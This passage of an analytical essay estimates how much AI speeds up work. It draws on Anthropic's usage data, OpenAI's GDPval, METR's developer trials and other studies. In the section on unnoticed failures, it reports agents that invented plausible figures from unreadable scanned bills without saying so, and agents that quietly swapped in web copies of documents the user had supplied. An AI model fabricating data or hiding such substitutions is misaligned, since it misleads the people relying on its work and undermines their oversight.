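where s is the task's share of all wages, as before. The estimate falls from 1.8 points to 1.2 for chat and 1.0 for the API. Even one point a year would return US productivity growth to its pace in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Anthropic's justification is that a task has many parts, and that workers may use AI only for the parts where it is effective. The success rate then acts as the share of the task that gets faster, and failures cost nothing.

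The larger multipliers on hard tasks matter less in this calculation because it uses logarithms. A multiplier of 12 is a third larger than one of 9, but its logarithm is only 13% larger. Weighting by their respective success rates of 66% and 70% reduces the difference to about 7%. An hour of college-level work therefore adds only slightly more to estimated growth than an hour of high-school-level work at the same wage.

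Anthropic then considered bottlenecks, the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up but that still have to get done. A teacher may prepare lessons faster and spend just as long in the classroom. Anthropic combined the multipliers within each occupation using the formula

M = (the sum over tasks of w × m^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where M is the multiplier for the whole occupation, w is each task's share of working time and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula becomes a weighted geometric mean, which gives the original estimate.

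If AI makes half the work in a job 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the multiplier for the whole job is 1.8 when σ is 0.5, 3.5 when σ is 1, and 4.4 when σ is 1.5. It is low when σ is 0.5 because the slower half limits the gain from the faster half. This formula keeps the division of working time fixed, so unless σ is 1, it gives smaller gains than Tom Cunningham's calculation, which lets people shift their time.

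The resulting estimates, in percentage points of extra growth a year, are:

| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Failures only | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bottlenecks only (σ = 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Failures and bottlenecks | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Failures cut the chat estimate by a third without bottlenecks, but by only about a tenth with them. In the example job, a success rate of 67% lowers the gain, measured in logarithms, by 33% at σ = 1 and by about 15% at σ = 0.5. If the unassisted half of a job already limits how fast the job gets done, making the other half less reliable reduces the gain by less. The API estimate is more sensitive to σ because API use covers fewer of the tasks in each job.

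### Experienced users

Success also depends on the user, though the January report treats it as a property of the task. In March 2026 Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else, using a sample from February 5 to 12.

The experienced users brought harder tasks. Understanding their prompts took 6% more schooling, and they were seven percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. Their success rate was still about 5 points higher, so difficulty is not all that affects success.

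Anthropic checked whether these users were choosing tasks that suit Claude. The difference shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared users within the same O\*NET task and the same narrow group of requests, such as financial analysis of particular companies. The difference was about 4 points when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and whether the use was for work, study or personal life.

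People may learn to use Claude better with practice. People who had used Claude longer were more likely to go back and forth with it and less likely to hand over a task in one go, which fits the idea that correcting Claude along the way raises success. But Anthropic can't rule out other explanations. Early users may have been more technical from the start, and people who got poor results may have given up before February, leaving only satisfied users in the group. Anthropic plans to follow the same people over time as it collects more data, which would help separate the effect of practice from these differences.

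Users' experience may hide part of the effect of difficulty on success. Suppose experienced users account for 60% of conversations on hard tasks and 40% on easy ones, and their success rate is 4 percentage points higher on both. The measured drop in success from easy to hard tasks would then be 0.8 points smaller than if both had the same mix of users. That is a fifth of the four-point drop in the January report.

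Hard tasks tend to get stronger models as well as more practised users. In February, paying users chose Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones, and they used it more for tasks from better-paid occupations. If the same person did every task with the same model, success would probably fall more steeply with difficulty.

As of the last update to its index page, on June 26, 2026, Anthropic hadn't repeated its comparison of multipliers across levels of schooling. The March report found that the average prompt on Claude.ai had become slightly simpler, needing 11.9 years of schooling instead of 12.2, as more casual users joined. For its June report, Anthropic changed how it samples conversations and surveyed about 9,700 users, 86% of whom said that AI made them faster, but it published no new multipliers or success rates. The multipliers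 of 9 and 12 therefore still come from one week of use in November 2025, mostly of a model whose time horizon was about two hours.

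## What failed attempts do to the multiplier

Anthropic's adjusted growth estimate treats a failed attempt as adding no time. But someone has to notice the failure and then either try again or do the task by hand. This extra time can eliminate most of a large multiplier, as it does in the paper on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark.

### From 90x to 1.12x

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the GDPval tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a legal brief, an engineering blueprint and a nursing care plan as examples.

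Patwardhan and colleagues tested AI models on 220 of the tasks. Other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabeled work from the models and the human expert, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time.

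The paper then estimates how much time a professional could save, from four quantities:

- H, the expert's time without AI, averages 404 minutes by the experts' own reports.
- M, the time the model takes, is about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5.
- R, the time an expert takes to review the model's work, averages 109 minutes.
- w, the win rate, is how often graders rate the model's work above the human's. It is 39% for GPT-5.

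It uses them to calculate three ratios:

1. Raw model time gives H/M, which ignores both review and quality.
2. If the expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task by hand when the model loses, the ratio is H/(M + R + (1 − w)H).
3. If the expert tries up to n times before taking over, the expected time is (M + R)(1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿH. As n grows, this approaches (M + R)/w.

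For GPT-5, one attempt and its review take about 113 minutes. Redoing 61% of the tasks adds 246 minutes on average, so the total is 360 minutes instead of 404. With unlimited attempts it is 291 minutes. The results for all four models, which can be reproduced from the paper's averages, are:

| Model | Win rate | Raw model time | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
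| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-4o has the highest raw speed but is the only model that slows the expert down, while GPT-5 saves the most time despite having the lowest raw speed. Review accounts for most of GPT-5's drop from 90x. Even if GPT-5 won every comparison, the expert would still have to check its work, and the ratio would be 3.6x.

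Some of the paper's assumptions are unfavorable to the models. It acknowledges that a professional would probably improve the prompt after a failure and get faster at reviewing, and that human work often needs review too. The review times also come from graders who were new to the task and had at least two pieces of work to compare. Someone who had set the task might need much less than 109 minutes to review the work.

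Other assumptions make the saving look larger. The calculation leaves out the time it takes to write the request, and GPT-5 saves only 44 minutes per task, so a request that took that long to write would cancel the gain. Shorter requests would take less time to write, but when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring the missing context.

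The calculation also multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, although models fail more often on long tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on a two-hour task and 20% of the time on a twelve-hour one. The average failure rate is 60% and the average length is seven hours, which gives 4.2 hours of redoing per task. The true figure is 5.2 hours, because the model fails more often on the long task.

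The time without AI is also uncertain. Elsewhere the paper gives the average for the same 220 tasks as 9.5 hours, not 404 minutes. Using 9.5 hours would make GPT-5's ratios 1.24x and 1.96x.

These scores are from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 83.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3%. If a tie counts as a success and the other times stay the same, the speed-up at 84.9% is 2.3x for one attempt and 3.0x for repeated attempts. Most of the remaining time would then go to review, whereas with GPT-5 most of it went to redoing failures.

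Later results are harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) used a variant, GDPval-AA v2, and reported Elo ratings, which compare models with each other rather than with experts. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer, more complex projects.

### Redoing the task or trying again

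The paper's calculation reduces to two rules if A, the time with AI, includes the review. Both rules assume that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one.

If the person redoes every failure by hand, they always spend A and have a 1 − p chance of also spending H. The expected time is A + (1 − p)H. Dividing H by this gives

effective multiplier = 1/(1/m + 1 − p).

Since 1/m is always above zero, the result is always below 1/(1 − p), however fast the AI is. That limit is 2x at a 50% success rate, 5x at 80% and 20x at 95%.

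If the person instead retries until the AI succeeds, and each try has the same independent chance of success, they need 1/p attempts on average. The expected time is A/p, so

effective multiplier = p × m.

Under this rule, the speed-up has no upper limit. For GPT-5 on GDPval, m is 3.6 and p is 0.39, and the two formulas give the paper's 1.12x for redoing and 1.39x for retrying. Retrying is worse than redoing for GPT-4o because its p × m is below 1, so getting a success takes longer than the expert would need to do the task alone.

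When people redo failures by hand, reliability soon matters more than speed. At a multiplier of 10 and a 60% success rate, the effective multiplier is 2. Doubling the AI's speed raises it only to 2.2, while raising the success rate to 80% raises it to 3.3. On the research tasks at OpenAI where agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, the effective multiplier cannot exceed 1.9, however fast the AI is. For the longer tasks, with a success rate of 35%, the limit is 1.5.

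### Software and personal tasks

In its January report, Anthropic compares two groups of requests to Claude, one for help developing and debugging software and the other for help with everyday personal tasks. Claude estimated that people spend about 15 minutes with AI on either kind of request.

| | Software development | Personal life management |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
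| Time with AI | about 15 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Success rate | 61% | 78% |
| Multiplier before counting failures | 13.2x | 7.2x |
| Effective multiplier with retries | 8.1x | 5.6x |
| Effective multiplier with redoing by hand | 2.1x | 2.8x |

Anthropic did not publish these multipliers. They come from applying the formulas to its rounded averages, so they are only approximate.

Software has a larger multiplier than personal tasks if people retry failed requests, but a smaller one if they redo the work by hand. A failed software request takes 3.3 hours to redo by hand, and 39% of software requests fail. This adds an average of 77 minutes to each software request, compared with 24 minutes for a personal task. Even if Claude could do software work instantly, the multiplier would be at most 2.6x, below the 2.8x for personal tasks.

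This reversal holds for any time with AI under about 40 minutes, as long as people spend the same time on both kinds of request. It would disappear if Claude's success rate on software were about 72% instead of 61%.

Software requests still save more minutes than personal ones, even after counting the time spent redoing failed attempts. The average time for a software task falls from 198 minutes to 92, saving 106 minutes, while a personal task falls from 108 minutes to 39, saving 69. A person who wants to save the most time per request therefore can't rely on the effective multiplier alone.

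Anthropic's adjustment to its growth estimate gives a third answer. It multiplies ln m by the success rate p, which is equivalent to using an effective multiplier of m to the power p. That multiplier is 4.8x for software and 4.7x for personal tasks. The choice of rule also affects Anthropic's finding that harder tasks have larger multipliers. If failed tasks had to be redone, the multiplier would be about 2.4x for both high-school-level and college-level prompts.

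### When retries fail for the same reason

The retry rule is too optimistic if the AI keeps failing at the same tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for SRE-Bench, a test in which models work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt. If every attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of success, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, but it solved 68.7%.

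A person who kept retrying the remaining tasks could wait a very long time. In practice they would eventually give up and do the work by hand, so the result depends on how many failures a retry can fix.

If people retry each failed software request once, then do any remaining failures without AI, the effective multiplier depends on how often the retry works. It is 3.9x if the second attempt also has a 61% chance of success. If the second attempt always fails when the first one did, it is 2.0x, slightly worse than the 2.1x from not retrying.

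Retries may be especially unlikely to work in the chat data, where the 61% already includes any corrections the user made. If Claude failed a job despite that help, trying again in a new conversation may have a much lower chance of success. The 8.1x for software is therefore probably too high, though some of these jobs might succeed with a better prompt or a different model.

### Failures that people can repair

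Assuming that people must redo all failed work by hand underestimates the speed-up if the work is partly usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-examine work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. The experts judged about 29% of it bad or catastrophic and 23% better than the human's work after all. Most of the rest was acceptable but weaker than the human's.

When GPT-5's work has to match an expert's quality, its success rate is 39% and the effective multiplier for one attempt is 1.12x. If the professional needs only something usable, so that only the bad and catastrophic work needs redoing, the success rate rises to about 82% and the multiplier to 2.2x.

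Sometimes a person can fix the one step that stopped the AI. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), an agent got stuck finding the files for a data analysis. A person found them, and the agent then completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. If that means 68.7% less time, the multiplier is about 3.2. The simple rule would have counted the agent's first run as a complete loss.

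Repairs can be added to the formula. If fixing a failure takes a share r of the time without AI, the effective multiplier is

1/(1/m + (1 − p)r).

| Time to fix a failure, as a share of the full job | Software development | Personal life management |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1x | 2.8x |
| 50% | 3.7x | 4.0x |
| 25% | 5.8x | 5.2x |

Software again has the larger effective multiplier once a repair takes less than about 37% of the time needed for the full job. Anthropic's data don't include repair times, so we can't tell which kind of task has the larger effective multiplier. The share of the job that a repair takes may also differ between kinds of task, since a program with one bug is often easy to fix, but a program built on the wrong design may have to be rewritten.

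OpenAI's agents often need help without failing completely. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that people had to step in on more than half of the jobs that would take a person four to eight hours. That help could be a short correction or most of a day's work, and the effect on the multiplier depends on which is more common.

### Failures nobody notices

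Someone who doesn't notice a failure won't spend any time fixing it. If people miss half of the failed software requests and redo the rest, the effective multiplier is 3.7x, the same as if they notice every failure and repair each one in half the time it would take to redo the work. The two cases look the same in records of how long the work took. But in the first case, about a fifth of all software requests end in faulty work that someone goes on to use.

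Wang and colleagues describe failures that would be easy to miss. One agent couldn't read the numbers in scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble extracting numbers from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. In both cases, the time savings would look real to anyone who didn't check the output against the original files.

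This was still a problem in late 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished but contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to fix.

A few bad errors can outweigh a small average gain. On GDPval, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses, or nearly 2% of all its work, as catastrophic because of errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 saves an average of 44 minutes per task with one attempt, so if reviewers missed all of these errors and each took about a working week to fix, the saving would be gone. The paper notes that its speed ratios leave out the consequences of such mistakes.

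### Speed on completed tasks

Some large speed-ups cover only the tasks the AI finished. Wang and colleagues compared four AI agents with 48 freelancers on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Programs checked the work at several points in each task. On tasks that both a person and an agent completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, a speed-up of about 8.5x. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans'.

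Leaving out the failures barely changed the speed, since the agents took 88.6% less time across all tasks. Even if the humans had succeeded every time, the agents would have succeeded on about 50% to 68% of tasks. Redoing the failures by hand would then limit the effective multiplier to between 2.0x and 3.1x, before counting time for instructions or review.

The freelancers in the study could choose their own tools, so it also offers some evidence on people who used AI themselves. Those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those without it. Those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. This fits the idea that review and repair take up much of the time an agent saves. But only about a quarter of the freelancers used AI, and three-quarters of those used it for particular steps, so the slowdown comes from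 about three people, who may already have been less skilled at the task.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is a more extreme case. Eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, were randomly assigned to a team with Claude or a team without it. Both teams tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude took about half as long.

For the second phase, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, do the programming itself. A researcher connected the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved Claude's commands. Claude was about 20 times as fast as the faster human team on the tasks that people had completed in the first phase:

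| | Time on the four tasks both teams completed | Claude's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 37.7x |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 18.9x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | |

The team with Claude also completed a fifth task. The team took 264 minutes for all five, compared with about 12 minutes for Opus 4.7, a ratio of about 22x.

The 20x figure compares Claude with the faster team, which was already using AI, so it is not a speed-up multiplier as defined here. The 37.7x figure does compare Claude with people working without AI, but they were beginners who had trouble connecting to the robot's sensors. A robotics expert would probably have been faster, which would make the multiplier smaller.

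Neither figure includes the final task, which gave the project its name: programming the robot to fetch the ball on its own. Both Opus 4.7 and the human teams that got that far failed at it, though a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded. Claude was fast and fairly consistent over three trials on the tasks it could do, so its failures were concentrated in the final task.

Someone who wanted a robot that fetches would still need a person for that step. If it took an expert two hours, whoever did the work before it, the whole project would take 384 minutes with the earlier human team and 132 with Opus 4.7. The advantage would fall from about 22x to 2.9x.

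## Randomised trials in which developers choose the tasks

METR has run two randomised trials on experienced developers' everyday work. Unlike chat transcripts, the trials give real times both with and without AI. The times with AI include any spent checking, repairing or throwing away its work, so they reflect the time lost when AI fails. But the developers decide which tasks to list, and in the second trial that choice made the results hard to interpret.

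### The early-2025 trial

The 16 developers whom Becker and colleagues recruited were regular contributors to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial had four steps:

1. Each developer listed issues, which are bugs to fix, features to add and similar pieces of work. METR asked them to split any issue that would take more than two hours.
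2. For each issue, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip assigned the issue to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". If AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool, or none.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and reported the time it took, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

The developers finished 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

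By chance, the issues with AI allowed were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε,

where T is the time an issue took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the forecast time without AI, and ε is the variation left over. The constants α, β and δ come from the data, and the percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. Like a geometric mean, the equation gives short and long issues equal weight.

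This gives the 19% increase in time, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%, or a speed-up multiplier between 0.72 and 0.98. Measuring time from the screen recordings instead of the developers' reports made almost no difference. The lower end of the interval is close to zero, though, and the interval is somewhat wider if the method also allows for chance in which developers took part.

### What developers believed

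Nobody whom METR asked for a forecast came close to the result:

| | Change in time | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84x |

The developers' beliefs barely changed after they did the work. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, what caused the gap between their belief and the result, and Rush replied that the trial does not fully explain it. Developers may have mistaken easier work for faster work. Some said that using AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended.

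Overconfidence in AI may also have caused part of the slowdown. Developers didn't have to use AI when they expected it to be slower, so a developer who always judged this correctly would lose no time by being allowed to use it. In the recordings that METR analysed, developers used AI on about 84% of the issues where it was allowed.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor's AI proposed, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve an issue, then deleted the result and started again by hand. In the recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on issues where AI was allowed reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it. Together, these would take about 16 minutes of a two-hour job, not including time spent writing prompts.

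### Forecasts ranked the issues correctly

Developers' forecasts of how much time AI would save were too optimistic throughout, but they put the issues in roughly the right order. Becker and colleagues sorted the issues by expected time saving. AI did not slow developers down on issues where they expected to save at least 33% of their time (a multiplier of 1.5 or more). The smaller the expected saving, the larger the slowdown.

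This result is tentative because each group contains only part of a small dataset. Becker and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any of their subgroup comparisons. The result still matters for the second trial, in which developers held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

Familiarity with the work seems to have made a difference too. The slowdown was larger on issues where developers considered themselves expert, and smaller on those where they had to look things up. One developer was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code) for the first time, and thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said that no agent could beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

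If a hard task is one that the person doesn't know how to do, this matches Anthropic's data, where harder tasks have larger multipliers. But the trial can't show whether AI speeds up long tasks more, because METR asked for issues that would take no more than two hours. One developer described the issues as normal work "sampled from the small end." Developers also deliberately dropped 24 issues, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard. The trial therefore includes few of the tasks that have the largest multipliers and the most failures in chat data.

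### A result about early-2025 tools

The 19% slowdown applies to particular tools used by developers who knew their projects extremely well. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. Becker and colleagues said at the time that their result did not rule out a speed-up with later models, or on small or unfamiliar projects.

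METR also looked for signs that practice with the tools helps. The only developer then known to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor was about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and including them reduces the experienced group's speed-up to roughly zero. Two developers are far too few to settle whether practice helps.

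### The late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, the collections of files that make up software projects. Many of the new developers' projects were smaller and less mature than those in the first trial. METR also cut the developers' pay to $50 an hour.

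During 2025, more open-source developers started using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task instead of suggesting pieces of code.

| | Change in time | Confidence interval | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
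| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Both late-2025 results are consistent with AI having no effect, but there is stronger evidence that AI's effect improved between the trials. The ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by 31%, from 1.19 for all developers in the first trial to 0.82 for those who returned. If the two estimates are independent, the confidence interval for the fall is about 5% to 50%. This calculation is rough because the 1.19 figure includes six developers who did not return, and the tasks were different.

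The new developers' smaller gain could easily be due to chance, because the two late-2025 intervals overlap so much. The gap may seem odd because the first trial suggested that AI helps more on small, new projects.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up is.

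### Missing developers and missing tasks

The main problem was that more developers refused to do half their work without AI, even when they could choose the tasks and METR paid them. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. These refusals made it harder for METR (2026) to recruit and keep developers, so the trial lacks some of the people who expect the most from AI. The lower pay probably made this worse, though METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause.

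The developers who did take part were selective about their tasks. When METR surveyed them, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, as random assignment could have required. One admitted to being "heavily biased" and avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

A single withheld job of that size can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight jobs:

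| | Time without AI | Time with AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven two-hour jobs | 14 hours | 12.7 hours | 1.1x |
| One 20-hour job | 20 hours | 2 hours | 10x |
| All eight jobs | 34 hours | 14.7 hours | 2.3x |

If the developer submits only the seven short jobs, the trial measures a multiplier of 1.1. That is correct for those jobs, but the developer finishes the whole list 2.3 times as fast with AI. A larger trial would have the same bias if developers kept withholding the same kind of job.

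METR says the withheld tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. But in the example, the developer withholds only one job in eight, and that job accounts for 59% of the hours without AI. METR does not report what share of working time the withheld tasks represent, so we can't tell how large the bias is.

If the developer submitted all eight jobs, METR's equation would give an estimate close to the geometric mean of the eight multipliers, about 1.45x, which is still below 2.3x. Withholding the long job lowers the estimate to 1.1x. The rest of the difference between 1.1x and 2.3x comes from giving short and long jobs equal weight.

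The two hours and the 20 hours are also only the developer's guesses. In the first trial, the ratio of time with AI to time without it was 1.19, about 1.57 times the 0.76 that developers had forecast. If the same error applied here, the long job would take 3.1 hours with AI, and the multiplier for all eight jobs would be 2.1. If the long job would really have taken ten hours without AI instead of 20, the multiplier would be 1.6, which is also well above 1.1.

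### Tasks that developers never finished

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one completed none of their AI-disallowed tasks. Unlike withholding tasks, which still leaves a fair comparison among those submitted, abandoning tasks after the coin flip may mean the two groups are no longer alike.

Suppose AI halves the time for every job. Four jobs with AI take 1, 1, 1 and 5 hours, and four similar jobs without AI would take 2, 2, 2 and 10. The averages are two hours with AI and four without, which gives the correct multiplier of 2. If the developer gives up on the ten-hour job, the average without AI falls to two hours, the same as with AI, so AI appears to save no time. METR's equation is less sensitive to one very long job, but its estimate would still fall from 2x to about 1.3x if all the jobs had the same forecast.

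This problem was small in the first trial. Excluding issues they dropped on purpose, developers failed to complete seven issues where AI was not allowed and six where it was. Developers who completed all their issues had a slowdown of 21%, close to the overall result.

METR found other problems that it considers less serious. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not easily say how long each task took. Some said that the quality of the finished work differed depending on whether they used AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote.

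### Which way the bias goes

METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. This assumes that AI would have saved more time on the tasks developers withheld than on those they submitted. The first trial supports that assumption, since developers' forecasts ranked issues in roughly the right order.

Developers may, however, withhold a job because it is tedious without AI, even if AI would not make it much faster. Many participants in the first trial kept using Cursor although it had slowed them down on average. The differences in quality could also matter. If developers wrote fewer tests when they used AI, the measured speed-up would be too large, because they would have done less work. METR doesn't say whether the work was generally better or worse with AI.

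I still expect the measured speed-up to be too small overall, because developers mostly describe leaving out the tasks and people that AI would help the most.

### A reanalysis by expected saving

METR published the data from the second trial, which let others check whether AI helped more on tasks where developers expected it to save more time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 6% across all developers and tasks. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest, which gives multipliers of 1.14 and 1.05.

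The gap is in the same direction as in the first trial, but this is weak evidence. TFD gives no confidence intervals, so the difference between 12% and 5% could be due to chance. TFD also chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because higher cutoffs seemed to produce a larger gap.

The cutoff also mixes up long tasks with tasks that AI speeds up a lot. A job developers expect to shrink from ten hours to nine is in the high-saving group, with an expected multiplier of only 1.1. A job they expect to shrink from 60 minutes to ten is in the other group, with an expected multiplier of 6. The comparison is therefore partly between long and short tasks.

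TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing data. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that these would have resembled the ones with the largest speed-ups in the trial. This gave a time saving of about 20%, or a multiplier of 1.25, which TFD does not present as a best guess. Half may be too high, since the 30% to 50% in METR's survey is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld. On the other hand, a job cut from 20 hours to two would be far outside the range of speed-ups that TFD used.

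A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the missing work could matter. If AI saves 6% of the time on the submitted tasks, the multiplier for all of a developer's tasks depends on the withheld ones as follows:

| Withheld share of hours without AI | Withheld tasks sped up 2x | Sped up 5x | Sped up 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.12x | 1.15x | 1.17x |
| 30% | 1.24x | 1.39x | 1.45x |
| 50% | 1.39x | 1.75x | 1.92x |

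The share of hours spent on the withheld tasks matters more here than whether AI speeds them up five times or ten. If they make up only 10% of the hours, even a tenfold speed-up barely changes the total.

### METR's proposed redesigns

METR has proposed six other ways to study the question. Each avoids some of the trial's problems but has a weakness of its own:

| Proposal | What it would fix | Main weakness |
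|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More developers might agree to work without AI and finish their tasks | Long jobs may not fit |
| Data on ordinary AI use | Nobody has to give up AI | No measured time without AI |
| Better surveys, combined with records of how people spend their time | Can include people who refuse to join a trial | People misjudge their own speed-up |
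| Fixed tasks that METR sets | Developers can't withhold tasks | The tasks may not resemble their usual work |
| Tests of agents working alone | No developers need to work without AI | Leaves out the time people spend on instructions and review |
| Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing | Reduces selection of tasks | More developers may refuse, and the trial needs more people |

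Randomising developers rather than individual tasks requires a larger trial because developers differ in their speed and the work they do. With only a few dozen people, those differences could easily hide the effect of AI. Developers assigned to work without AI might also put off a 20-hour job until the trial ends, so this design would not fully prevent them from selecting tasks.

Trials of this kind are possible when companies take part. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three experiments, with 4,867 developers in total, that randomly selected who got an AI coding assistant. Those with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. The assistant only suggested code completions, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents.

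The experiments also counted tasks instead of timing them. Completing 26% more tasks in the same time is a multiplier of 1.26 only if the tasks stay the same size. Developers with AI might split their work into smaller pieces, so Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks before the coin flip. Studies also differ in what they measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures related to productivity, with a typical study using five. They concluded that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

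### Results since the second trial

METR does not appear to have repeated its trial comparing work with and without AI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June instead lists a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling. Its *Notes*, where METR researchers post less formal work, also include an analysis of coding-agent transcripts.

In November 2026, METR tried out a version of the fixed-task design. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked every participant to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing AI model. They randomly assigned each participant to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up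 of 1.8x.

Participants could not withhold the task, and nobody had to work without AI. But because everyone used AI, the 1.8x compares two models and doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI. That speed-up would be about 3.6x for Fable 5 if Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task, and 1.8x if Opus 4.6 gave no speed-up. The pilot can't distinguish between these cases. It also can't show whether the speed-up is larger on harder work, because it covers a single task.

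## Experiments that assign easy and hard tasks

Developers in METR's second trial withheld some tasks. Participants can't do this when researchers choose and assign the tasks. If AI saves more time on hard tasks than on easy ones in such an experiment, the participants' choice of tasks can't be the reason.

These experiments use short, artificial tasks, which may make AI look more useful than it is at work. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programming with and without AI. In laboratory studies, AI raised productivity by 0.73 standard deviations. The estimates were 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Part of the gap may come from differences in what the studies measured, since nine timed tasks and most of the others counted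 commits (saved changes to code).

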